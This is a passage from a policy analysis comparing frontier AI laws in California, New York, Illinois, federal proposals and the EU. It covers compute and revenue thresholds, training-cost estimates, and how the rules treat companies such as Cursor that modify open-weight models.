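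The earlier print also barred a large developer from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended Act has no such ban, and it measures a company's size by its revenue instead of by its spending on training.

Hochul's memorandum, as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), provides that a frontier developer reporting an incident with a model "modified by an unaffiliated third party" may explain the limits of its knowledge. This assumes that the original developer still has to report after someone else changes its model, which slightly favours the first reading of the compute definition, although both companies could have duties at once. The Act's amended reporting section doesn't repeat the provision.

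### Illinois and its audits

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), it goes significantly further than the other two laws by requiring a yearly independent audit. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires this audit only for large frontier developers. The auditor, who must have no financial interest in the developer and must see unredacted documents, checks whether the developer has followed the rules on frameworks and reports. SB 1047's final text would have required a yearly audit of every developer of a covered model, whatever the developer's revenue.

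Illinois also defines a frontier developer differently from California, as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" for one. It omits California's words "the person has used, or intends to use," which are the best support for counting only a modifier's own compute. Acme's argument is therefore somewhat weaker in Illinois, though a court would have good reason to read two such similar laws alike.

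| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Registration of large developers from January 2027; frameworks and audits from January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | More than 10^26 FLOP | The same | The same |
| Upper tier | Revenue above $500 million, with affiliates | The same | The same |
| Additions for the upper tier | None beyond the duties listed above | A disclosure statement every two years and a share of the regulator's costs | A yearly disclosure statement, a share of the costs and a yearly audit |
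| Ordinary deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Exemptions besides size | No exemption for universities | Accredited New York colleges doing academic AI research, and the Empire AI research consortium | No exemption for universities |
| Modified models | Later training counts towards the threshold; the developer must have "used" enough compute | The same wording | Later training counts; no separate words about what the person has used |
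| Main civil penalty, for the upper tier only | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's university exemption is the only one in the table that depends on what a developer does. It covers a college only to the extent that the college is doing academic research on AI, so it might not protect a college that sold access to a frontier model.

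### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Two members of the House of Representatives, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, introduced a federal bill called the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. It would replace much of the three state laws. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same compute threshold but divides developers into three tiers. For the upper two, it looks at both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

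- A frontier developer has trained, or started to train, a model above the threshold.
- A large frontier developer also has more than $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion of AI spending.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion of revenue and at least $10 billion of AI spending.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) sets out duties that increase with a developer's size. Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large ones would also publish a framework, register, and pay for a yearly audit. Very large ones would have to hire a federally licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether they were managing catastrophic risk well enough. The verifier would report every six months, according to the Foundation for American Innovation.

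The lowest tier would give small developers heavier duties than California does. Their reports would have to cover a model's capabilities and risk assessments, which SB 53 requires only of large developers. They would also have to report any theft of a model's weights, whereas California counts a theft as an incident only if it leads to death or injury.

Rep. Jay Obernolte said in a press release that the bill "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". Requiring both revenue and AI spending does this better than requiring revenue alone. The supermarket chain would fall in the lowest tier at most, because it doesn't spend $1 billion on AI.

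LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records that the House referred the bill to two committees on 23 July, the day it was introduced, and lists no later action. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Congress had not passed any federal AI law by mid-October, when it was out of session until after the midterm elections.

The Great American AI Act, another federal draft from 2026, applies a revenue threshold to "frontier developers" themselves, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. A company below the threshold would be fully exempt from the rules for frontier developers, instead of being placed in a lower tier.

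### Anthropic's draft and the dispute over 10^25 FLOP

In October 2026, Politico revealed that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. The draft reportedly set its compute threshold at 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected that this threshold would cover startups.

Taken alone, the number supports Sacks. A training run of that size costs about $10 million, which many startups could raise. Some might not even need that much, because if the draft counts compute as the second reading of SB 53 does, a startup could cross the threshold by fine-tuning a free model. The 400-billion-parameter model in the earlier examples took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, before any fine-tuning.

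Compute was only one of the tests. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft grew out of a framework Anthropic published in June. Under that framework, the rules apply only to developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly spending on AI research exceeds $1 billion. A startup that has spent $10 million on a model is far below both figures.

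This reply is convincing if the draft contains the framework's tests. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represented the framework's proposals, which suggests that the tests are in it. They would still apply to a startup that had raised enough money to spend $1 billion a year on research, but such a company can afford to write a safety plan.

With those tests in place, a lower compute threshold would mainly affect large companies, by covering more of their cheaper models, including some that no state law covers. For example, if a large developer trained a very efficient model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the draft would cover it but the state laws would not.

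The size tests can give quite different results. Each company in the table has trained its own model with more than 10^26 FLOP. The amounts are yearly and have stayed the same for three years.

| Company | State laws | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup: $30 million revenue, $100 million AI spending | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Research company: no revenue, $2 billion AI spending | Lower tier | Lowest tier | Covered |
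| Growing AI company: $400 million revenue, $600 million AI spending | Lower tier | Middle tier | Not covered |
| Retailer: $20 billion revenue, none from AI, $200 million AI spending | Upper tier | Lowest tier | Not covered |
| Established AI company: $3 billion revenue, $5 billion AI spending | Upper tier | Top tier | Covered |

The main weakness of a revenue test is that it can miss companies like the research company, which spends more on AI than most of the others and might have the most capable model in the table, but has nothing to sell yet. The FRONTIER Act has the same gap, because a company must meet both of its tests to move up a tier.

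The draft would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. A developer too small for the federal rules might then lose its light duties in California without any federal duties replacing them. Mowshowitz criticized the override more generally in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, because he thought the draft was too weak a federal standard to justify it. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, told critics that the company planned to revise this part.

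In November, Baker Botts still described the bill as an early, private draft and one of several competing proposals. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Senators John Thune, Amy Klobuchar and Ted Cruz drafted another bill on catastrophic risks.

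### Where capability still matters

Capability still matters under these laws. A large developer's framework under SB 53 must describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, and the safeguards it applies as a result. If a large company owns Zenith, its framework could require almost no safeguards for models that score below a stated level. Zenith would still have to publish its reports, but it could avoid most of the practical expense.

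This is similar to SB 1047's testing route, but better in one respect because the public can read the framework. However, the developer chooses the threshold, and SB 53 doesn't require a safety margin or an allowance for later modifications. The developer can be fined for breaking its own rules, but not simply for writing weak ones.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict any frontier developer's model, regardless of the company's revenue, after finding that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Provisional orders would last up to 45 days and final ones up to 90, unless the Secretary renewed them on a new finding. A small company exempt from the audits would still be subject to these orders. They would not cover a model below 10^26 FLOP, however dangerous it was.

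Under another provision, which comes closer to an exemption, a Commerce Department official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds to leave out models and developers whose activities don't present catastrophic risk. If the official found that models trained with less than 3 × 10^26 FLOP were no longer a concern, a single regulation could release all their developers from their duties. This would be far simpler than judging claims one by one, but if one unusual model in the group were dangerous, its developer would be released too.

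The official could raise a threshold but not lower it, even though the bill directs the official to take account of more efficient training methods, which make cheap models more dangerous over time. Congress would have to act if a model trained with 10^25 FLOP became a serious threat.

Cheap models might also affect the FRONTIER Act's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available". A developer could argue that its model adds no such risk if anyone can get the same help from a free open-weight model. That would bring back the rising baseline of SB 1047's June text. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source *other than* a foundation model, which suggests the drafters did not want developers to use each other's models as an excuse. The state laws contain that exclusion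 but not the words "is not publicly available", so the argument is weaker there.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill that Senator Bill Cunningham introduced in February, offers a different kind of relief. A developer would not be liable for critical harms that it had not caused intentionally or recklessly, provided it published a safety protocol and a transparency report. This protection depends on the developer's conduct rather than on how dangerous its model is, so developers of harmless and very dangerous models would have to publish the same documents to qualify.

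### Revenue as a substitute for evidence

Revenue is much easier to check than capability, which requires interpreting test scores. A company's accountants have already calculated last year's revenue before training starts, and a regulator can demand the figures. Counting affiliates' revenue also makes it harder for a company to avoid the threshold by splitting itself up.

SB 53's rules for updating its definitions favour this kind of test. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes by 1 January 2027 and every year afterwards. Its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page invites public input. The department has to consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them, how simple that question is, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. SB 1047's exemption would have done badly on all three criteria. A developer could claim it early only by forecasting,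 and outsiders would rarely have seen the evidence.

However, revenue figures can be out of date. If a company earns $400 million in 2027 and $2 billion in 2028, it stays in California's lower tier until January 2029 and could release its most important model before then. The FRONTIER Act would reduce this delay by checking revenue over the previous 36 months at the start of each month.

The larger problem is that revenue mostly measures whether a company can afford the duties. It indicates danger only because the richest AI companies have usually trained the strongest models. That connection weakens as methods improve, because a company with little revenue can then build what only a leading company could build a few years earlier. An exemption based on capability would account for that change if the developer tested its models honestly and someone checked the results.

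Revenue thresholds are easiest to justify when the duties are light. SB 1047 would have required a shutdown capability and strong security before training, so wrongly covering a harmless model could have cost its developer a lot. SB 53 mainly requires large companies to publish a plan and follow it. A company with $500 million of revenue can do that cheaply for a harmless model, and a procedure for proving the model harmless might cost more than it saved. If legislators add expensive duties, as Illinois has begun to do with audits, large companies with weak models will have a better case for an exemption.

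Legislators could also combine the two approaches by using a company's size to decide whether it must pay for audits, and its test results to decide whether it needs safeguards. Even a small developer above the compute threshold would have to run basic tests of its model's weapons and hacking skills. If the results were worrying, the developer would take on the security duties of a large company. Otherwise, it would have no further duties. The tests would cost a small developer more than SB 53's seven-item report, but probably far less than the training run.

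## Companies that build on cheap open-weight models today

The open-weight models that companies build on are mostly too small to fall under the American frontier laws. The table gives Epoch AI's compute estimates for five of them, and shows how much further training another company could do before it crossed the European Commission's one-third threshold and became the provider of its own version. The cost estimates assume a price of $2.50 per 10^18 FLOP, which is worked out below.

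| Base model | Released | Estimated training compute | One-third line | Estimated cost of reaching the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.6 × 10^24 | $4 million |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1.4 × 10^24 | $3.5 million |
| GLM-4.7 | December 2025 | 4.4 × 10^24 | 1.5 × 10^24 | $3.7 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 1.9 × 10^24 | $4.8 million |
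| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | 9.7 × 10^24 | 3.2 × 10^24 | $8 million |

The Kimi figure can be checked against *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. That model has 32 billion active parameters and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which comes to about 3 × 10^24 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token. Moonshot trained it further to make K2.5, and Epoch AI's total implies about 30 trillion tokens in all.

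A model trained with relatively little compute can now match one trained with far more. On Epoch AI's general index, where GPT-5 scores 150, Kimi K2.5 scores 148.4 and xAI's Grok 4 scores 147.1. The margins of error on the last two scores overlap, so it is safer to call those models equals. Training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, some 86 times as much as K2.5 and more than any other training run Epoch AI knows of, though the Grok 4 figure is speculative. A threshold of 10^26 FLOP covers Grok 4 but not K2.5.

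Some newer base models are much larger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. If Moonshot trained K3 on as many tokens as K2, training used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold for systemic risk. If it used the 30 trillion tokens estimated for K2.5, the total was 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, well over it. K3 would need 160 trillion tokens to reach the American threshold.

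Other developers get strong results from fewer active parameters. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a model with 23 billion active parameters as the best or second-best open-weight model on most coding and agent benchmarks. A developer could train a model of that size on 72 trillion tokens before reaching even the European threshold.

### What 10^26 FLOP costs

Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, converted compute into money with a formula:

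cost = FLOP ÷ (peak chip speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a training run actually achieves, and 3,600 is the number of seconds in an hour. They studied Chinese companies that used Nvidia's H800, a chip with a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second. They assumed utilisation of 15 to 35 percent and prices of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. With values from the middle of both ranges:

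1. One chip does 9.89 × 10^14 × 0.25 × 3,600, or about 8.9 × 10^17 FLOP an hour.
2. A run of 10^26 FLOP therefore takes about 112 million chip-hours.
3. At $2.25 an hour, the run costs about $253 million.

Combining the two ranges gives $120 million to $560 million. Training with less precise 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about 50 percent faster, lowers that to roughly $80 million to $370 million.

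These are assumptions for runs in 2024 and 2025, and a company with newer chips might pay less. They still suggest that the earlier figure of $1 per 10^18 FLOP, or $100 million for 10^26, is near the bottom of the range. If 10^26 FLOP costs $250 million, then contrary to what Mowshowitz expected, SB 1047's $100 million minimum would not exclude any model over the compute threshold, because every such model would cost more than $100 million.

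Reinforcement learning costs more per operation because much of the time goes to generating attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. Denain and Wu estimate chip utilisation during this training at 5 to 20 percent. At 10 percent, 10^18 FLOP costs about $6.30, so a dollar buys 40 percent as much computation as in ordinary training.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor, an American company that sells a programming tool, has documented its use of a cheap base model better than most companies. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that Cursor compared several base models and chose Kimi K2.5. Cursor first trained K2.5 further on a large collection of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on programming tasks in simulated Cursor sessions.

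Cursor's launch announcement in March 2026 didn't mention Kimi. Users worked out that Kimi was the base model, and Moonshot then confirmed it. Moonshot's statement, which Willison (2026) reproduced, also said that Cursor had access through an authorised commercial partnership. According to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026), Cursor's Lee Robinson said that only about a quarter of the compute used for the final model came from the base.

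Cursor released Composer 2.5 in May. It was again built on K2.5, and this time Cursor named the base model, in *Introducing Composer 2.5*. Cursor's own training accounted for 85 percent of the compute, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*. BestHub's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* divides the other 15 percent equally between K2 and K2.5, which fits the estimate that Moonshot roughly doubled K2's compute to make K2.5.

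A model's total compute is its base model's compute divided by the base model's share of the total. For Composer 2, that is 5.8 × 10^24 ÷ 0.25, or about 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, of which Cursor added about 1.7 × 10^25.

This figure may be too high, because 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP is enough for ordinary training on about 90 trillion tokens, three times as many as went into K2.5. Robinson did not say whether "compute spent" meant operations, chip-hours or money. If he meant chip-hours or money, and Cursor's chips ran at 10 percent utilisation and Moonshot's at 25 percent, Cursor added only 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The table uses both readings, and every figure in it is an estimate.

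| | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model's compute | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP | 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Cursor's share of the total | About 75 percent | 85 percent |
| Added compute, if the share counts chip-hours or money | 7 × 10^24 | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| Added compute, if the share counts operations | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| Total | 1.3 to 2.3 × 10^25 | 1.9 to 3.9 × 10^25 |

Cursor is also training a larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total compute. That would be 1.9 to 3.9 × 10^26 FLOP if the comparison is with Composer 2.5. *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint AI model could ship today* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 8 July that the two companies were about to launch their first joint model.

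### How the rules would treat these products

The next table applies three sets of rules to Cursor's models, using the estimates above. For contrast, it adds a startup, Acme, that fine-tunes Kimi K2.5 with 10^23 FLOP for about $250,000.

| Product | SB 1047, 5 June text | SB 53 | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acme's fine-tuned K2.5 | No duties: derivative model | No duties: below 10^26 FLOP | Acme is not a provider, since it added less than 2 percent |
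| Composer 2 | No duties: a new model, but too small | No duties: below 10^26 even with the base counted | Cursor is the provider; systemic risk presumed if the base's compute counts |
| Composer 2.5 | No duties: a new model, but too small | No duties: below 10^26 even with the base counted | Cursor is the provider; systemic risk presumed on its own compute alone |
| Joint model trained from scratch | Full duties or an exemption | Frontier model, with duties that depend on revenue | A new model with systemic risk presumed |

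Composer 2 is a real example of a company becoming a developer rather than a modifier because its base model was cheap. Cursor added at least 120 percent of the base model's training compute, well above SB 1047's 25 percent threshold, but the resulting model would have been too small for the bill to cover. Cursor's change in status has a practical effect only under the European rules.

On the higher estimate for Composer 2, Cursor's own training exceeds 10^25 FLOP. On the lower estimate, Composer 2 passes 10^25 only with Moonshot's compute included, so whether Cursor had the duties for systemic risk would depend on whether Moonshot's compute counts. For Composer 2.5, Cursor's own training passes 10^25 on either estimate, so the duties wouldn't depend on Moonshot's compute.

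Cursor could contest the presumption in two ways if it offers the models in the EU. It could argue that Composer's tasks are too narrow for it to be a general-purpose model, but that is difficult because Composer also answers questions, writes plans, searches the web and runs commands on a computer. Or it could notify the Commission and argue that Composer lacks the capabilities of the most advanced models. The main obstacle to this second argument is Composer's programming skill, which is closely related to hacking. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Composer 2.5 ranked third on an independent index of coding agents. Cursor could more easily argue that Composer lacks advanced capabilities in biology, because it specialised the model in code.

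SB 53's revenue test makes no difference to either Composer model, because Cursor has no duties under the law for a model below the compute threshold. Cursor reportedly earns more than $2 billion a year, far above the $500 million that defines a large developer. SpaceX announced plans in April 2026 to buy Cursor, which would combine the two companies' revenue, but Composer 2.5 would still be below the compute threshold.

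*Frontier-scale RL with Kimi K3* (Feng and Bertoncini, 2026) describes a service from the company Applied Compute that lets customers retrain all of K3's nearly three trillion parameters. The company tested the service by training its own coding agent. Customers who can pay for the service no longer need the engineering skill to train a model of this size.

### Capability that the compute total misses

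The compute used for Composer's extra training at least counts towards a threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes ways to make a model more capable with compute that may not count, or with much less compute.

When a developer distills a model by training it on the answers of an older "teacher" model, the law generally doesn't count the compute used to train the teacher. The EU is a partial exception, because it counts compute used to generate synthetic training data. But generating a trillion tokens with Kimi K2.5 takes only about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly 1 percent of the compute used to train it.

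Developers commonly distil models, which means training one model on another's outputs. Counterpoint Research reports that DeepSeek used its R1 model to write step-by-step reasoning data and then fine-tuned six smaller open models on it. The American company Thinking Machines used data from Kimi K2.5 in the later training of its own open model, Inkling. Developers also distil closed models without permission. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude, according to Denain and Wu.

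Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut compute by up to a factor of 10. Part of their evidence is that distilled models are often about a tenth the size of their teachers, but that doesn't show they are as capable. In their most direct comparison, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a factor of 2.5.

A developer can **expand** a small model by copying its parameters into a larger one and training from there. The studies that Pistillo and Villalobos collected report compute savings of 20 to 76 percent. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes enlarging an earlier model from 128 to 320 "experts", the specialised parts that a model switches on as needed, and starting the new model with selected weights from the old one. The European total would probably include the older model's compute, but the rules do not adjust for the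 compute saved.

**More computation at the time of use** can improve a model's results by letting it try a problem many times or reason about it at length. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual computation on each request can replace a hundredfold increase in training. None of the thresholds they examined counts this extra computation. A determined attacker can afford it even if an ordinary business can't. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 case in which researchers used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000.

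**Other people's experiments.** Legal totals count the run that produces a model but not the failed attempts that taught the developer how to do it. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for about 10 percent of OpenAI's research computing budget in 2024, and for 12 percent of Z.ai's and 23 percent of MiniMax's in slightly later periods. A company that learns from a leader's published methods can skip some of the spending on experiments, but Denain and Wu found only weak evidence that followers do, since Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's.

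### How quickly the compute needed is falling

Ho and colleagues' central estimate was that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year. Newer figures vary widely around that. Moonshot AI reports in *Kimi K3* (2026) that K3 is about 2.5 times as compute-efficient as K2, released a year earlier, though this is the company's assessment of its own progress.

A comparison between companies suggests a faster fall. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores 149.7 on Epoch AI's index, almost the same as GPT-5 eight months earlier, with about a seventh of the compute. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Epoch AI's compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, and DeepSeek may have benefited from others' models and published research as well as its own better methods.

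Companies that modify models are affected too, because any line set as a share of the base model's compute falls when that compute falls. Crossing the one-third line on a base as good as Kimi K2.5 costs about $4.8 million today. If efficiency improves 2.5-fold in a year, crossing it on an equally good new base will cost $1.9 million. If efficiency improves sixfold, it will cost $800,000. A company could therefore cross the line even if its own training had become no more dangerous.

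Open-weight base models are not far behind the best closed models. Epoch AI estimated the average gap in general capability at four months in the first part of 2026, and the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October.

### Proposals for regulating modifiers

Pistillo and Villalobos reject adding the compute from all later training to the base model's total. Most fine-tuning uses less than 1 percent of the original compute, and regulators could not track it all. The website Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama at the end of 2024, and Counterpoint Research counts over 113,000 for Qwen.

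They propose counting further training only once it exceeds 15 percent of the original compute. The figure comes from research on how a model's prediction error falls as compute grows. They treat a 2 percent fall in error as the smallest reliable improvement, and work out the compute it takes:

compute multiplier = 0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 percent, rounded up to 15. A modifier that passes 15 percent adds its compute to the base model's, and has duties only if the total exceeds the ordinary threshold. This rule was written for a federal order with a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. President Trump later rescinded the order, but the rule would fit the state laws equally well.

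This solves one problem with proportional thresholds. A hobbyist who doubles the compute of a tiny model exceeds 15 percent but stays far below 10^26, so no duties apply. Under the European guidelines, the same hobbyist could become a provider, though with limited duties. Composer 2 would exceed the 15 percent threshold many times over and still trigger no duties in the United States.

The proposal also adds up training done in several instalments, so a company could not avoid the threshold by splitting its work. If the rule extends to instalments by different companies, a company that modifies a model has to find out what training every earlier developer did. Moonshot trained K2 and K2.5, and Cursor then made Composer from K2.5. That is manageable with two companies, but many anonymous developers may have modified a model on Hugging Face.

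The 15 percent figure marks the smallest detectable improvement in general prediction, not the smallest dangerous one. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that some methods greatly improve performance with 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. A compute threshold will miss these methods unless it is set so low that it also covers an enormous number of harmless projects.

#### Rules for distilled and expanded models

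Pistillo and Villalobos propose two remedies for distillation. One would regulate a distilled model of any size if its teacher was above the threshold. The other would divide the threshold by ten for all distilled models, to 10^25 FLOP in the United States and 10^24 in the EU.

The first remedy resembles the rule that New York dropped from the RAISE Act. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, in *Beyond FLOPs*, found the same criteria in an Arizona bill, HB 4098. The remedy would have missed both of Counterpoint Research's examples, because the teacher models also took relatively little compute to train. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24, below even the European threshold. Yet the remedy could cover a small team that trained a modest model on a leading chatbot's answers. Orca, a distilled model that Pistillo and Villalobos cite, had six developers.

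The second remedy would cover more of the important models. In the EU, every base model in the first table would be above the reduced threshold if its developer had used distillation, but a regulator would have to show that it had. Denain and Wu mention that Z.ai's GLM-5 often identifies itself as Claude. Z.ai may have trained it on Claude's answers, or GLM-5 may only have picked them up from web data. A developer may not know how much of its training data came from other models.

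They would handle expansion by reducing the American threshold to 5 × 10^25 FLOP, or 2 × 10^25 to be cautious, with European thresholds a tenth as high. This is easier to enforce, since a developer knows whether it copied weights from an older model. They would handle computation at the time of use by converting the extra amount into equivalent training compute and adding it to the total. That works poorly for an open-weight model because its developer cannot know how much computation other people will use on a request, so the model's legal status would depend on whichever user runs the most computation.

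#### Lower thresholds for dangerous fields

Legislators could instead set a lower compute threshold for training in a dangerous field. The rescinded federal order used 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, a thousandth of its general threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn describe a similar rule, still in force when they wrote, on American investment in Chinese AI companies. Its threshold for prohibiting certain deals is 10^25 FLOP in general and 10^24 for biological sequence models.

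These thresholds address the specialised biology tools that SB 1047 would not have covered. They would not apply to someone who fine-tuned a general model on laboratory manuals, because manuals are ordinary text and make up a tiny part of the model's training data.

Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn object to FLOP thresholds more broadly, because a developer might stop training just below the threshold and release a less reliable model than it could have made. They also oppose vague tests of several qualities, which they think would discourage innovation by creating uncertainty. Legislators who accept both objections would need some other numerical threshold, and revenue, the one the states chose, has the weaknesses described earlier.

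#### When the modifier does not know the base's compute

Every proportional rule depends on the original model's training compute, which modifiers may not know. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-V4-Pro used 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP, only 3 percent below 10^25, so the true figure could be on either side of that threshold. A company that crosses the one-third line with this model should expect to take on all the European duties for systemic risk in either case. If the true figure is above 10^25, crossing the line triggers the full duties. If the estimate is right, adding a third brings the total to about 1.3 × 10^25, which also triggers them. The duties would be limited to the modification only if the total stayed below 10^25.

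Kimi K3 is a harder case because whether it has systemic risk depends mainly on its training compute, which the modifier doesn't know. At $2.50 per 10^18 FLOP, the Commission's substitute limits correspond to about $8 million of training if the base model has systemic risk and about $80,000 if it doesn't. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk could settle the question if K3 is on it. If it isn't, the modifier can't tell whether K3 is below the threshold or the Commission hasn't dealt with it yet.

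The developer of the base model could resolve this by publishing one figure. SB 1047's disclosure rule would not have applied to any of the five base models in the first table, because they are all too small. A disclosure rule for every widely used open-weight model would add very little work for developers, who already know the figure, and would let modifiers calculate their own position before they start training.
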